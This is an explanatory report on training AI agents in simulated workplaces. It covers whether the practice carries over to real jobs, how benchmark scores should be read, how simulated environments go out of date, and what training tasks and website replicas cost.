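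Practice in a simulated workplace can teach a rule only if the learner can find it. WorkGenesis requires the request or the files to settle every rubric item, and its repair step fixes any item they don't settle. This makes the grading fair, but the learner never practises on tasks where only a colleague knows the answer. A new clerk learns such answers by asking, or by making a mistake and being corrected. A generator could give the rule to a simulated colleague who reveals it only when asked, though simulated people have so far tended to volunteer too much. A company could also run a pipeline like WorkGenesis on its own private files, or a deployed model could build its own practice from them, but either approach would miss whatever nobody had written down.

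## Testing whether simulated practice carries over to real work

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in a simulated accounts office with one accounting program and a thousand invoices, until it pays those invoices correctly. The model may have learned careful bookkeeping, or only the quirks of that program. To find out which, the laboratory has to test the model on work that differs from its training, and it can increase the difference step by step.

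| Test | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in a known environment | Invoices the model has never seen, in the same program | The model didn't just memorise the answers |
| New software | A different accounting program | Its skill doesn't depend on one program's buttons and messages |
| A new occupation | Payroll or purchasing, with no such tasks in training | It learned working habits that are useful in other jobs |
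| A real employer | A month in a real accounts office | Its skill survives unwritten rules, missing information and other people |

Each test also needs a comparison with the same model before the practice. A model might do well in an accounting program it never practiced with only because the program's manual was in its pretraining text.

### New tasks and new software

Practice usually carries over well to new tasks in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on only the easier tasks in a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

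A slightly harder test combines familiar programs in ways the model hasn't practised. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models of three sizes completed more of these tasks after training. No training task needed more than 14 tool calls (commands to a program), but the models with 4 and 8 billion weights also improved on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, got worse at longer tasks late in training.

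Unfamiliar software is much harder. Xi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B in five environments: the shop, a search engine for answering questions, a text version of Minecraft crafting, a house where the model does chores, and a grid world where it moves around and handles objects. They then tested every copy in all five.

| Practised in | Shop | Search | Crafting | Chores | Grid world |
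|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Chores | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, practice raised scores by 41 points in the environment where it took place and by 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and five fell.

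The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment came when a model trained on search was tested in the shop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. The largest loss came when a model trained in the grid world was tested in the shop. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. An accounting simulation that always displayed the permitted next steps might do similar harm.

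Training in one environment after another caused little forgetting. After a copy of the model trained on the shop and then on crafting, its shop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at crafting than a copy trained only on crafting. Longer sequences caused more forgetting, mainly in search and chores. A laboratory can probably teach a model new skills without it losing most of its old ones.

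*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments at a time (a shop, household chores, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. In the version of the experiment that covered all four, all twelve scores in unpractised environments fell. Practice at chores, for instance, cut success in the shop from 38.3% to 30.5%. The model had recently had supervised training on examples from three of the four environments, so part of the loss may have come from that training wearing off.

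Both studies used small models and environments that have little in common, so their results may understate how much one office program prepares a model for another. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic workplace, the support desk of an invented computer-parts shop with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. After training on 1,000 tasks there, GLM 4.6, a large open model, raised its pass rate on 150 withheld tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%.

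They also tested GLM 4.6 on Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 programs, such as grading coursework or managing servers. Its success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, a gain about 60% as large as the one at the support desk. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. An employer would probably care more about this figure, because it measures how reliably the model completes a task.

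This is encouraging evidence for transfer to new software, at least when the work has a similar structure. But Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells environments. They didn't train a second model in a less realistic support desk, so their results don't show how much the realism helped. Their four outside tests all involve using tools, so the results also don't show whether the model got worse at tasks that don't.

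### Adding environments and computing power

Even if practice in one environment carries over only a little, practice in hundreds may carry over more. *RLVE* (2025) tested this on 50 environments withheld from training, and all four models did better on them after practicing in a larger collection. Each training environment could generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of environments.

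Adding training environments improves scores less as their number grows. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the fastest gains up to 500 environments. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 environments to 422 raised the score on an outside test only from 35.0% to 37.5%.

These studies don't separate the different kinds of variety. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did so with models of 4 to 14 billion weights. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on withheld tasks, and fitted this formula:

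loss = *K* × *D*^(−*α*) + *L*

*D* is the amount of one kind of training material, *K* is a constant, and *L* is the loss that remains however large *D* becomes. A larger *α* means adding material helps more. To halve the part of the loss that more material can remove, a developer has to multiply *D* by 2^(1/*α*).

| What the developer adds | *α* | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
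| Different "worlds" (software projects, apps or websites) | 0.44 | About 5 times |
| Different tools, data formats and graders within a world | 0.28 | About 12 times |
| Different tasks | 0.26 | About 14 times |
| More rollouts of the same tasks | 0.11 | About 550 times |

He and colleagues varied each quantity by a factor of 32 at most, so the 550 is a long extrapolation. A simpler comparison supports the same ranking. They trained a model on 64 coding environments in two ways, using the same computing power. The model solved 18.0% of problems in projects it had never seen when all 64 environments were variants of one software project, and 26.1% when they covered eight projects.

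It isn't obvious how this applies to offices. A second building firm might count as a new world or as new content in the old world, and new content alone hardly helped (*α* = 0.07). Presumably it depends on whether the firm has its own software and rules or only different invoices.

A laboratory can also add computing power, but estimates of its value differ. In 2025 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated the returns from charts that OpenAI had published for its o-series models. Patel quotes him as saying that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take something like a 1,000,000-fold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Amodei sounded much more positive in February 2026, when he told Patel that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, as others had reported for math contests. He compared this to the scaling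 of pretraining.

The two claims are compatible. "Log-linear" means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. A millionfold increase is six tenfold ones, so if each added five points, the whole increase would add 30. Amodei didn't say how many points Anthropic gets per tenfold increase. The gains he described were also on the kinds of task that Anthropic trains on, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

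How much a model gains from computing power also depends on how the developer uses it. With the same total computing power, He and colleagues reached 42.9% on withheld problems by putting nearly all of it into repeated rollouts, and 51.3% by dividing it among environments, tasks, rollouts and a larger model. With an eighth as much, the division made little difference. Even their largest run used only about 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, and the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used nearly 8,000 times as many, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. Those models have improved greatly since Ord's estimate, but laboratories don't publish how much computing power that took.

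### From one occupation to another

In another Surge AI study, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 good attempts by another model, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can resolve problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

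The change seems to have been in how the model worked. After training, it ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one project, the untrained model rewrote some code and checked only that its new functions were in place. The trained model also looked for other parts of the program that still used the old functions, and fixed those parts.

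The trained model solved 77 programming problems that the original had failed, but its total rose by only about 42 out of 731, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

This result comes from one training run, with no comparison to the same amount of practice on software. Qwen had also learned a great deal about programming in its earlier training, so the run doesn't test a completely new occupation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the office tasks taught the model to apply such knowledge more reliably. That would help in any occupation that pretraining covers well, but it wouldn't supply facts or skills the model never had.

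Imitation and reinforcement learning may improve different kinds of tasks. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on generated office work, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation produced the larger gains on office tasks, while reinforcement learning produced the larger gains on other occupations' tasks, which the training targeted less directly. Training therefore seems to transfer between occupations, but these results don't show how many occupations a laboratory can leave out.

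### Tidy environments

Testing an AI only in a tidy environment can overstate how well it will do in real work. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that success in Turing's Calendar Gym was about 90% with exact calendar identifiers and about 40% with ordinary descriptions. If four in five requests in a real office used ordinary descriptions, the overall success rate would be about 50%, while a laboratory that had tested only requests with exact identifiers would expect 90%.

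More than half of the failures came from malformed arguments rather than the wrong choice of tool, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The model usually picked a suitable command but filled it in wrongly. An example would be typing "design team" where the program expected an identifier. A model could practise looking up the identifier first, but it has no reason to learn this if every practice task supplies one.

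Calendar Gym shows that a tidy environment can badly overstate a model's ability, but these figures come from testing, not training, so they don't show that untidy practice would fix the problem. The Meta study gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall in the household chores, to half of the rollouts in an environment. For one version of their model, practice at ordinary chores had cut the success rate in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. With the added details, the rate fell only to 23.8%, and the model learned the chores just as well.

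On the box-pushing puzzle, the same model did slightly worse with clutter (11.2% against 14.0%). Liu and colleagues also mention text from the shop as one possible source of clutter for the chores. If they used it, some of the gain in the shop could come from familiarity with that text. But clutter helped in most of their comparisons, and it takes almost no effort to add. In an accounts office, it might be newsletters and other people's invoices in the clerk's mailbox.

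How realistic an environment looks seems to matter less. Training on the abstract puzzle preserved the model's other skills better than training on the lifelike household did, perhaps because the puzzle gave the model more text to interpret and took more steps. That explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only four environments.

### What high scores on public tests show

Buyers of AI models usually see scores on public tests, not controlled experiments. Four of these tests come closest to office work.

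| Test | The work | The score | Recent high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each ending in a product such as a report | How often experts prefer the model's work to a professional's, without knowing which is which | GLM-5.2: a rating of 1510 (September 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Long tasks by bankers, consultants and lawyers, spread over many files and programs | Share of tasks that meet strict criteria | GLM-5.2: 29.7% (September 2026) |
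| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects | Share of projects done at least as well as a paid professional did them | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% (July 2026) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 short tasks in a virtual desktop | Share of tasks completed | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% (August 2026) |

GLM-5.2 is an open model, and the best closed models probably score higher on GDPval and APEX-Agents. GDPval results are also hard to compare because they use three different scoring methods. In the original method, which *DAYJOB* (2026) describes, experts compare a model's work with a person's. GLM-5.2's 1510 is an Elo rating, so it doesn't show how often the model matched a professional. *OfficeTown* (2026) scores 79 of the tasks with a rubric, and reports that training in simulated organizations raised a small model's score from 65.75 to 73.65.

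According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), GDPval emphasises the quality of the finished product, while APEX-Agents emphasises keeping a long piece of work on track. A model that writes excellent memos could therefore do well on GDPval and still lose track of a long task that involves working through a banker's files.

The Remote Labor Index is the test closest to paid work. Its projects, which include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives their total value as $144,000. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase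 in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%.

That is a sixfold rise in about nine months. Some of it may be due to better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety also upgraded. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Even large gains on these tests don't show that practice transferred to new kinds of work. A laboratory could honestly raise its model's score by buying several hundred environments that resemble the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, without using any of the test's own questions. The test would then measure that model's success on new tasks in a nearly familiar environment, while it might measure another laboratory's model on transfer to a new occupation. Outsiders can't tell which, because laboratories don't publish lists of the environments they train on.

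After training on generated office work, the 4-billion-weight model in *Agent-R²* scored 51.0% on GDPval, ahead of an older Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which scored 48.0%. The small model probably had not become the better worker in general, but some of what it learned did carry over to a task still close to office work. It also beat the large model on OfficeQA, a test of finding figures in documents. It had scored 2.2% on that test before training, and the large model scored 13.8%.

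Even if an AI hadn't been trained for a benchmark, a high score on it would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that AI that improves on them should also become more useful in practice. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. In these tasks, someone has already decided what the client wants and gathered the files, which is much of the work in many jobs.

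### Real employers

A proper test with real employers would compare two versions of a model, one with practice in simulated accounts offices and one without. Researchers would assign them at random to real accounts offices that had contributed nothing to the training. Each office would give its model the same handbook it gives new staff, and managers who didn't know which version they had would count its mistakes over a month. None of the studies above does this, so the claim that simulated practice carries over to a real employer is plausible but unsupported, and the available field evidence is only indirect.

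Companies have been cautious about letting agents work alone. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. By comparison, a successful rollout in Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks typically took 30 to 40 turns. The survey is old for this field, and the practitioners said their main difficulty was reliability, which improved in the support-desk study.

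The clearest case of AI changing a real workplace is Anthropic, where the evaluator METR found that research had sped up greatly, mostly because of the company's own models. But Anthropic knows its own work better than it knows any customer's, and it can train its models for that work, so its experience is weak evidence about workplaces such as a builder's accounts office.

Job adverts cover far more employers. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 34.8 million US job postings and estimated each listed company's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moved with weekly use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, the difference was 4.7%. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. It could mean that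 agents already do some junior employees' work, or only that managers expect them to. The data can't show whether practice in simulated offices contributed to the decline.

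## Keeping simulated workplaces up to date

Even if practice in a simulated accounts office carries over to a real one, the real office will keep changing after someone copies it. Staleness is the resulting gap between an environment, or a model trained in it, and the real software and jobs.

A replica becomes outdated when the software it imitates changes. The maker of the clerk's accounting program might move the "pay" button, add a confirmation step or rename a command that other programs rely on. Builders can usually find such changes by comparing the replica with the latest release.

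The job can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the finance director decides that she must approve any price difference over £500, even if the purchasing manager has already agreed to it. An invoice for £5,400 against a purchase order for £4,800 then has to wait for her approval. The simulated task is now wrong, because its grader still gives full marks for paying the invoice at once. Tax rates, prices and the mix of tasks can change in the same way.

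Correcting the replica and the task doesn't change a model that has already trained on the old ones. The developer still has to retrain it, release a new version and get the employer to switch. A supplier could have an up-to-date replica in March while employers still use a model trained in last year's version.

### When software changes

Training a model on an old interface can make it perform worse than no training at all. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces from different eras of web design but the same tasks and content. They trained a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts on one or several versions. The table shows its success rate (%) on each version. Version 1 is the oldest design, version 5 resembles today's websites, and version 6 is mostly a plain, minimal design.

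| Trained on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Practice on version 1 hardly helped even on version 1 itself, and it roughly halved success on version 5. The changes between these versions are much bigger than those in a normal update, so a model one release behind would presumably lose far less.

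Outdated experience was also worse than none in *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026), which tested an agent on single updates to nine Android apps. The agent, a small model on a phone-like device, could follow paths recorded in earlier runs. In the updated apps, it succeeded 47.7% of the time without a recorded path, 37.6% with paths from the old version, and about 93% with paths from the new one. The researchers picked updates that changed something along a recorded path, so a typical update would do less damage. The paths are also more like saved notes than model weights.

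The agent was also slow to detect steps that the update had broken. In 62% of cases, it still found something to press at such a step and continued for about three more steps before anything seemed wrong. In an accounts office, one such step could send a payment that the clerk only meant to save as a draft.

The commands that programs send to one another also change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries (collections of ready-made code), all made after the tested models' training data ended. They described each change to 11 models and asked for a working example. About 75% of the answers adopted the change, and only 43% of those ran. The models were small or old, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best models.

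A model can also be too new for the software it has to use. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) sets the same 316 coding tasks with older and newer versions of 13 libraries, chosen because their commands had changed. Without any information about the version, Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4% of the tasks with the newer libraries and 31.5% with the older ones. Many employers put off upgrades for years, so training only on the latest release would leave some of them with a model that tries to use features their software lacks.

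For websites, researchers can compare replicas with the live originals. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes how volunteers and coding agents rebuilt 153 sites. Changes to live sites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a 2024 test, out of date, which is roughly 10% a year if the rate was steady. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on the replicas than on the live sites, but they ranked in the same order on both. Changes to the live sites explain only part of this gap, because live sites also block agents. A laboratory could use the replicas to choose the best of several models but would overestimate how often that model would succeed on live sites.

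A replica that differs from the original site in many details can evidently still teach a model to use that site, at least while the replica is fairly new. A model with 4 billion weights that practised in *WebHarbor*'s replicas scored 81.2% on WebVoyager's live sites, none of which it had practised on. A model that started from the same weights and practised on live sites scored 74.1%, though it was tested earlier, when the sites may have been different. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Fara-1.5*. They built replicas of four sites, including GitHub and Apple's, and adding practice in them raised success on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%.

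### When jobs change

Changes to jobs are harder to measure than changes to software, which come with release notes. Economists mostly rely on job adverts. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) uses nearly all US online job postings to track how the skills in each occupation changed between 2007 and 2019. It describes the value of work experience as a race between learning on the job and skills going out of date. Graduates in fast-changing subjects such as computer science start with a large pay advantage, but it shrinks quickly, and they tend to move into slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. A model with fixed weights is worse off than these graduates, because its skills go out of date and it gains no lasting experience to make up for it.

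Newer figures come from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data. Its *With Job Skills Evolving Faster than Ever* (2025) reports that 32% of the skills US employers asked for in the average job changed between 2021 and 2024. In the fastest-changing quarter of occupations, 75% did. At a steady rate, these figures correspond to about 0.13 and 0.46 a year. An earlier report, which AlbanyCEO's *37% of the Top 20 Skills Requested for the Average US Job* (2022) summarises, found a 37% change in the top 20 skills over five years, or about 0.09 a year. Change therefore seems to be speeding up, though the two reports may measure it slightly differently. Lightcast names AI as the largest cause.

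Job adverts can exaggerate change, because employers sometimes reword them without changing the work. Security Management's *Today’s Workplace Changes Outpace Current Skill-Building Strategies, Report Finds* describes a survey of 1,500 US workers by the training-software company TalentLMS. In it, 47% said that some of their skills had become outdated in the past five years, while about half didn't report any outdated skills. Adverts can also miss changes that matter a lot to a model. An advert for an accounts clerk would list the same skills before and after the finance director's new rule.

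O*NET isn't much help in keeping simulated workplaces up to date, because its survey rounds are so long that a typical occupation's description is at least two years old. A laboratory that builds tasks from it may be simulating a job that has since changed.

### An illustration of how often to refresh

A simple model gives an idea of how much a refresh schedule matters. Suppose a share of tasks changes at a constant rate *d* a year, and the developer brings all the environments and the model up to date every *T* years. After *t* years, the share of tasks that are still current is e^(−*dt*). Averaging the rest over the whole period gives:

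average share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*)) / (*dT*)

When *d* = 0.2, staleness is 4.8% for refreshes every six months and 17.6% for refreshes every two years. For small *dT*, it is close to *dT*/2, so refreshing twice as often roughly halves it.

The formula holds only if a newly trained model reaches employers at once. If training, testing and release take *L* years, the model is already *L* years old when employers first get it, and the average becomes 1 − e^(−*dL*)(1 − e^(−*dT*)) / (*dT*). The last column below includes a six-month delay.

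| Rate of change (*d*) | Half-yearly refresh | Yearly | Two-yearly | Half-yearly, with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (average US job, from adverts) | 3.2% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| 0.20 (example above) | 4.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.46 (fastest-changing quarter) | 10.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 29.0% |

The delay nearly triples staleness under a half-yearly schedule, so a laboratory that already refreshes often might gain more by releasing faster.

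These percentages are only an illustration. The rates from adverts count skills, while the formula needs rates for tasks. The formula also treats a moved button and a new approval rule as equally serious, although a model will probably find the button and may break the rule for months. Real changes often come all at once, for example at the start of a tax year, so the average can greatly understate the problem in that month. The formula leaves out entirely new kinds of task, which never appeared in the environments. A model may also succeed at an out-of-date task if it can adapt when it sees the change.

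### Ways of keeping up

Coding agents can now do much of the work of rebuilding a replica, but they need supervision. In a pilot of 26 sites, *WebHarbor* found that 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had functions that were broken or too shallow. Human reviewers usually needed two or three rounds of one to two hours per site to get these fixed. This is a modest amount of work for a popular website, though each replica covers only the parts its tasks require. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) has a coding agent rebuild a site from screenshots, which won't show every rule the site applies after someone presses a button.

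Suppliers could save effort by checking only the tasks that a release has broken. When an app changes, Wu and colleagues' system replays its recorded paths in the new version and marks the first step that no longer leads to the expected screen. It could replay 87% of the paths. Logins, payments or the state of the device blocked the rest. A supplier could do the same with old successful rollouts. This would catch the moved "pay" button but not the finance director's rule, because the old rollout would still run.

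Another remedy is to vary the interface during training, so that the model learns to look at the screen before it acts. After training on versions 1 to 5 of Ishmam and Marino's sites, the small model scored 29.7% on the unseen version 6, compared with 23.0% without training and 17.8% after training only on version 5. The five-version training also used about five times as many examples as the single-version training, so variety may not explain the whole difference between them. Such variation is easy to produce. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers six simple apps that can take on thousands of appearances and run on a single ordinary processor.

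Varying fonts and colours prepares a model for only some of the changes an update can make. *MAGNET* (2026) distinguishes changes in how a control looks from changes in the steps a task requires, such as a currency setting that moves to another menu. A training set should vary both. Li and colleagues note that simulated websites often leave out delays and shifting interfaces, and *WebForge* (2026) describes generated sites that add delays, pop-ups and cookie notices. Builders would still have to vary the company's rules separately.

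A developer can also give the model current documentation at the time of use. In Ashik and colleagues' tests, full documentation raised the share of runnable code from 43% to 66% among answers that had adopted the change. Prompting the models to reason or check their own answers added about 11 percentage points. But documentation can be incomplete, and a model may fall back on what it learned in training. With the newer libraries, documentation slightly lowered Kimi-K2.5's score, from 41.4% to 40.4%, while a method that let the model read the relevant parts of the installed code raised the score to 46.3%. In one of Le-Anh and colleagues' examples, another method led a model to write "base_url" where the installed code used "baseurl", and the program crashed. For an accounts clerk, the closest equivalent would be checking the program's own settings instead of relying on a manual that may describe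 another version.

Software makers know about updates before anyone else, and some work with AI developers. Barber and Denain mention that OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Partners like these could supply a test copy before each release, so that the replica is ready when the update comes out. They could also make their programs easier for agents to use. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that design changes alone, including stable layouts and consistent controls, raised agents' success on selected tasks. But the maker of an accounting program doesn't know who must approve a payment at each company that uses it.

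More frequent model releases would help with all of these changes, as long as someone has noticed them. But repeated training costs money, and a model may forget old versions as it learns new ones. Models that Ishmam and Marino trained on version 6 of their sites and then on version 1 got worse at version 6. *GUI-AC* (2026) reports sharp drops in reward each time training moved to a new kind of interface. Forgetting isn't inevitable, since Xi and colleagues found very little of it when they trained a model in two environments in turn. A laboratory would probably have to keep training on some old material anyway, because some employers won't have upgraded.

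### Whether general ability makes staleness harmless

Patel describes optimists who expect models to keep getting better at learning within a session. If they are right, this maintenance will matter less and less, because a model that can work out how to use any program it opens wouldn't need to have practised on the latest version.

For changes that the model can see, this looks largely right. In the tests on updated Android apps, a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 97.5% of the time without any recorded paths, about twice as often as the small model. GPT-6 Astra now passes about 95% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks when a model judges the results, or 87% at best under the scripted checks. Older models were far less reliable when apps changed. In tests by Ullrich and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded at sending a message between 20% and 75% of the time, depending on the app's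 appearance and content.

Even capable models face some risk when an interface changes. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tested agents with disturbances added to the interface, and the safety score of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. If a button keeps its name but does something new, the model can't detect the change until it presses the button. This is a small problem if the model can undo the action, but a serious one if the button sends money.

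The argument is much weaker for silent changes of policy or custom. If the finance director's rule is in the current handbook, a capable model can follow it, as long as it opens the handbook and doesn't rely on what it practised. In Ashik and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the answers did not reflect a change that the prompt had just described. Better models probably make this mistake less often, but thousands of rewarded rollouts under the old rule could give a model a strong habit of following it.

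If the director announced the rule only in a meeting, even a very capable model couldn't work it out from the invoice. It would have to ask someone, or pay incorrectly and be corrected afterwards. A capable new employee would make the same mistake but would normally remember the correction. A model with fixed weights would need a saved note or some form of learning from live use to retain it.

None of these studies tests a change of this kind. The "policy" updates in Wu and colleagues' study are new dialogs and permission prompts, which appear on the screen. Researchers could test this in a simulated accounts office by changing the approval rule halfway through a month. In some runs the new rule would appear in the payment program, in others in the handbook or an email to all staff, and in others only in a colleague's complaint about a wrong payment. The number of wrong payments before the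 model adapted would show how far general ability can make up for training in an outdated workplace. Researchers could also compare a model that had practised under one fixed rule with one that had practised in offices where the rules kept changing.

If the second model did better, laboratories would have a good reason to train models to look up the current rule instead of memorizing a particular one. This matters most for the many rules that only a few workplaces use. A laboratory can follow the updates to a popular accounting program, but it has no way of knowing that one building firm has changed who approves its invoices.

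## What it costs to train once for everyone or to learn in each workplace

A laboratory could build an environment around one construction firm's approval rule, but only that firm would benefit. A skill that thousands of firms need can justify spending much more, because every copy of the model has the skill and the developer can spread the one-time cost over all the later uses, which economists call amortization. How much of the long tail a laboratory should simulate therefore depends partly on the cost of practice and on how many workplaces share each skill.

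### Prices of tasks and replicas

The most detailed public prices date from January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel say a website replica usually costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter.

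Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals, which keep a laboratory's rivals from training on the same material, cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The premium presumably compensates the supplier for lost sales.

Mercor's revenue offers a rough check on whether task prices have changed since January. The company took in about $93 million a month from model developers in the first half of 2026, and Foody says some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from it. If one laboratory bought that many and those sales made up all of Mercor's revenue, each task would cost about $1,900. Mercor has other customers and products, so its average price per task is probably lower, which would put it within the January range.

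Competition may lower the price of environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete on price. Investors in those companies also cover part of the cost, but Anthropic has to manage many suppliers. Coding agents have probably made simple replicas cheaper to build, though checking tasks still takes skilled people.

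### Why a cheap task can be a false economy

The price of a task is only part of what a laboratory spends on it, because the model then has to practise it many times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of that practice as follows:

1. An attempt at an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so the estimate assumes 500,000 tokens a year later.
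2. Customers paid $15 per million tokens for the output of Grok 4, a leading model at the time. At that price, one attempt costs $7.50.
3. A model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run, which costs $480.
4. The laboratory uses each task five times, in experiments and in training models for release. This brings the total to $2,400.

The $2,400 is therefore a forecast for about August 2026, and nobody measured it. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480.

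Erdil and colleagues argue that a laboratory shouldn't try to save a few hundred dollars on writing a task when training a model on it costs much more. A task that costs $1,000 to write and $2,400 to train on costs $3,400 in total. Using a $100 task would reduce the total only to $2,500, so the cheaper task would be better value only if the model learned at least 74% as much from it. They predicted that laboratories would move away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and start paying a few thousand dollars per task for work by full-time experts.

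Erdil and colleagues had a commercial reason to make this argument, because their company, Mechanize, builds training environments. Their reasoning holds up, but its strength depends on the price of computing power. They use the price customers pay for tokens, which includes the developer's profit, because the developer could have sold the same computing power. This is right only if customers are waiting to buy it. If the practice cost a third as much, or $800, the $100 task would be better value than the $1,000 one as long as the model learned more than half as much from it.

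Paying more doesn't guarantee a better task either. A $2,000 task with a broken grader wastes as much computing power as a $200 task with the same fault. The argument for paying more is strongest for blind solves and attacks on the grader, which reveal such faults before training starts. It is weaker as a case against generated tasks for small models, because practice costs much less with a small model.

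### The price of a catalogue

These figures allow a rough, purely illustrative estimate of the cost of covering every digital job. The O*NET database lists about 10,000 tasks that don't require a body. If a laboratory wrote 100 training tasks for each, it would have a million. Writing them would cost $1 billion at $1,000 each, and training on them would cost another $2.4 billion at $2,400 each.

Replicas would add fairly little, since even 1,000 of them at $300,000 each would cost $300 million. The price per task matters more. At $200 to $2,000 each, writing the tasks would cost between $0.2 billion and $2 billion. If $1,000 is a non-exclusive price, exclusive rights to the whole catalogue would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

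A leading laboratory could afford the catalogue's total cost of $3.4 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Anthropic plans to spend even more on computing power, up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The catalogue would cost about 0.6% of that maximum.

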